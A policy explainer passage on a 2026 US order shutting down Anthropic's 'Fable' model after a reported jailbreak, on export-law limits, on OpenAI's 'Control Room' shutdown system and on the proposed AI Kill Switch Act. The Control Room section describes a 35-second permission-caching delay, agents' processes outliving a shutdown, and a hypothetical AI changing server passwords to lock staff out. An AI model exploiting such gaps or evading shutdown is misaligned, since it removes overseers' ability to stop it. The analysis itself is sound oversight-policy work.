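Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, share information about serious jailbreaks, and provide compute for government testing. Some of this continued existing work. Anthropic did not describe the promises as conditions for lifting the controls.

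### Was the order justified?

Sacks said the jailbreak could make the model work as a cyber weapon. This worry is reasonable. Anthropic itself says that Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and that only the safeguards kept Fable's users from those abilities. If a bypass had unlocked them broadly, waiting for a full investigation could have caused harm.

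The published evidence suggests a much smaller problem. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but some officials told the Times that Amazon's document was misleading because OpenAI's leading model had the same abilities. The Commerce Department's own testers agreed that Fable's safeguards were very strong. They and British officials had reviewed the model before its release.

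Anthropic's comparison doesn't rule out that someone could have extended the technique to more dangerous tasks. That possibility might have justified a pause of a day or two for testing, but it is harder to see why the controls lasted 18 days. An official told Axios at the start that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. That reason is separate from any flaw in Fable and could apply to any sufficiently capable model.

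If Anthropic's tests are right, the order was a false activation. Some critics suspect misuse, because the company was already fighting the administration in court. It had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks and a White House official denied any connection between the order and the dispute, and other officials had been pushing for a contract between Anthropic and the National Security Agency. The public record doesn't settle the motive, which would have been easier to judge if the order had gone through a process with published grounds.

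The shutdown may also make companies less open with the government. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that officials had cleared the model and then disabled it within a day of a corporate complaint. Developers gain less from sharing their test results if a favourable review does not protect them.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework plausible on its face but doubts that it clearly covers people who use a model over the internet.

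American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Sending a model's weights abroad would easily count as an export. But a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, and the weights never leave the company's servers. The government has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law didn't cover it.

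Commerce could reply that access gives away the technology indirectly, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to reconstructing a program's human-readable code from the version that a computer runs, which programmers can sometimes do with much effort. The rules still don't treat showing a foreigner the computer's version as an export, so, according to the essay, it would be odd to treat access to a model more strictly.

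The essay also notes that the letter covered foreigners of every nationality, although the regulation it cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it. Anthropic disagreed with the order but had already complied, as most companies facing criminal penalties would. An order can therefore stop a model for weeks even if it is legally doubtful.

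### Stopping research jobs in 35 seconds

After a company withdraws a model from customers, its own researchers can still run it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. OpenAI has built a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

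OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system connects every research job in which a model produces output, including runs that generate training material. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explained in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) that when OpenAI's monitor finds a problem in a model's reasoning or actions, it can alert staff or pause the job, depending on the risk.

To stop a job, the monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job asks for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses. The refusal can be delayed because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions instead of checking each time. During a 35-second delay, 1,000 agents each writing 100 tokens (pieces of words) a second could produce 3.5 million tokens. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

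If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs it covers get no more output until it is working again, so an AI system could not keep itself running just by disabling the switch. The drawback is that a fault could halt all of OpenAI's most advanced research at once. A research laboratory can tolerate that more easily than a hospital could, and OpenAI uses other controls to take down its public services.

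Control Room can't undo what an agent has already done. Programs that the agent has started on other companies' computers may keep running, and so may any copy of the model outside OpenAI's systems. The switch is also software, and the Washington Examiner describes a hypothetical AI that changes the passwords on its own servers to lock people out. Staff would then have to cut the power.

A fast shutdown switch saves little time if people take hours to decide whether to use it. In June, more than four hours passed between the first call to Anthropic and the letter. An emergency plan for AI models therefore needs rules for deciding quickly as much as a fast switch.

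### Falling back to a weaker model

A company could switch everyone to a less capable model instead of ending a service. Anthropic already does this for individual requests. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, the user gets a notice, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The gateway could handle every request this way during an emergency.

The main benefit is that a false alarm costs less. Suppose that a dangerous model would do harm *H* if nobody acted, that the probability of the danger being real is *p*, and that acting causes disruption *D* either way. Acting is worthwhile if:

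*p* × *H* > *D*

Suppose *H* is 100. If a complete shutdown does 25 units of harm, officials should act only when they think the danger is more than 25 percent likely to be real. If falling back does 5 units of harm, they can act at any likelihood above 5 percent, and so earlier and on weaker evidence. The numbers are invented, and the calculation holds only if falling back removes the danger completely.

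In June, switching to Opus 4.8 would not have removed the abilities that alarmed officials, because it was among the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. A fallback model has to lack the dangerous ability, and the company has to test for that in advance. The company also has to keep an older model ready to run, with enough computers to serve everyone who suddenly needs it.

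Falling back to a weaker model is riskier when the original model is the threat. The weaker model would inherit the instructions, notes and files from any unfinished agent task, and might continue a harmful plan. It would be safer to stop the tasks already under way and offer the weaker model only for new ones.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The June order and the Hugging Face attack a month later both fed into the AI Kill Switch Act. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would make developers keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models, and to report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Its main terms are:

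| Question | Terms of the bill |
|---|---|
| Which companies does it cover? | Those earning at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than $100 million of compute |
| Who can order a slowdown or shutdown? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| On what grounds? | Incidents such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
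| What is the penalty for having no off-switch? | Up to $2 million a day |
| What is the penalty for defying a shutdown order? | Up to $20 million a day |

The revenue and compute thresholds come from Tom's Hardware, the grounds from TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, and the penalties from Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would write the detailed rules and update the definitions every year.

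The thresholds exclude small developers, but also a new company that has trained a very powerful model and not yet sold much. Among the companies that are covered, the larger penalty of $20 million would be almost 15 days' revenue for one earning $500 million a year, but less than four hours' revenue for one earning $50 billion.

The bill also excludes incidents during *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately provoke a model into misbehaving. This is sensible, because developers would test less if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown order. But the Hugging Face attack began in a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Depending on how CISA interpreted the exclusion, it might cover the incident that the sponsors cite. The rules could avoid this by excluding only tests that stay inside the developer's systems.

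The bill is H.R. 9917 (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026), and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists it as in committee. Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass it this year. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The case for the bill, and the questions it leaves

Lieu argues that the government now has no option between doing nothing and causing a worldwide shutdown, and that an emergency is the wrong time to invent a procedure. Under the bill, the government is meant to restrict a model first and shut it down only as a last resort. The June order supports his argument well. Officials chose an export law, and its terms led to a worldwide shutdown when a narrower restriction might have been enough.

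Supporters also say no law guarantees that developers can stop their own systems. Anthropic showed that it could withdraw a public service, so the requirement would probably make the most difference inside companies, where a model can run for weeks before release.

Three months after the bill was introduced, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) wrote in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers had left it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what would be shut down and when this would be justified.

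The bill gives the decision to one cabinet secretary, who would have to consult two other officials. All three serve the same president, so consultation is weak protection against an administration that wants to punish a company. Requiring a judge's approval within a few days would be stronger, and an urgent order could still take effect at once. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism.

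Officials ordering a shutdown would need to define what they wanted to stop. An order could cover one customer's account, one ability, a model's public service, or every copy the company runs, including those used in research. The scope is harder to define when two products share one underlying model, as Fable and Mythos do.

The duty to maintain an off-switch is hardest to apply to open models. No covered company could publish a model's weights if the duty applied to every copy, but if it applied only to copies on the company's own computers, an order would leave all the others running. In August, Lieu spoke of the danger from "closed-weight models", which are the ones a shutdown order can reach (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). One of the models that matched Fable in Anthropic's tests was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.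 Moonshot has published the weights of other models in that series, and an American order could not have recalled them.

A threshold of 10 deaths is a clear ground for an order, but it is met late. "Loss of control" could justify an order early enough to help, though it would be easier to dispute. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Officials could use such a scale to explain an order, but they would need their own testers because the companies drafting it profit from keeping models on sale.

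The Amazon report would probably not have met the bill's reported grounds, because nobody had lost control of Fable and Anthropic knew of no jailbreak that had led to harm. But passing the bill might not prevent another order like the one in June, because an administration could choose whichever law required less evidence unless Congress also limited the use of export controls. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, also looks to Congress to settle who has this power.
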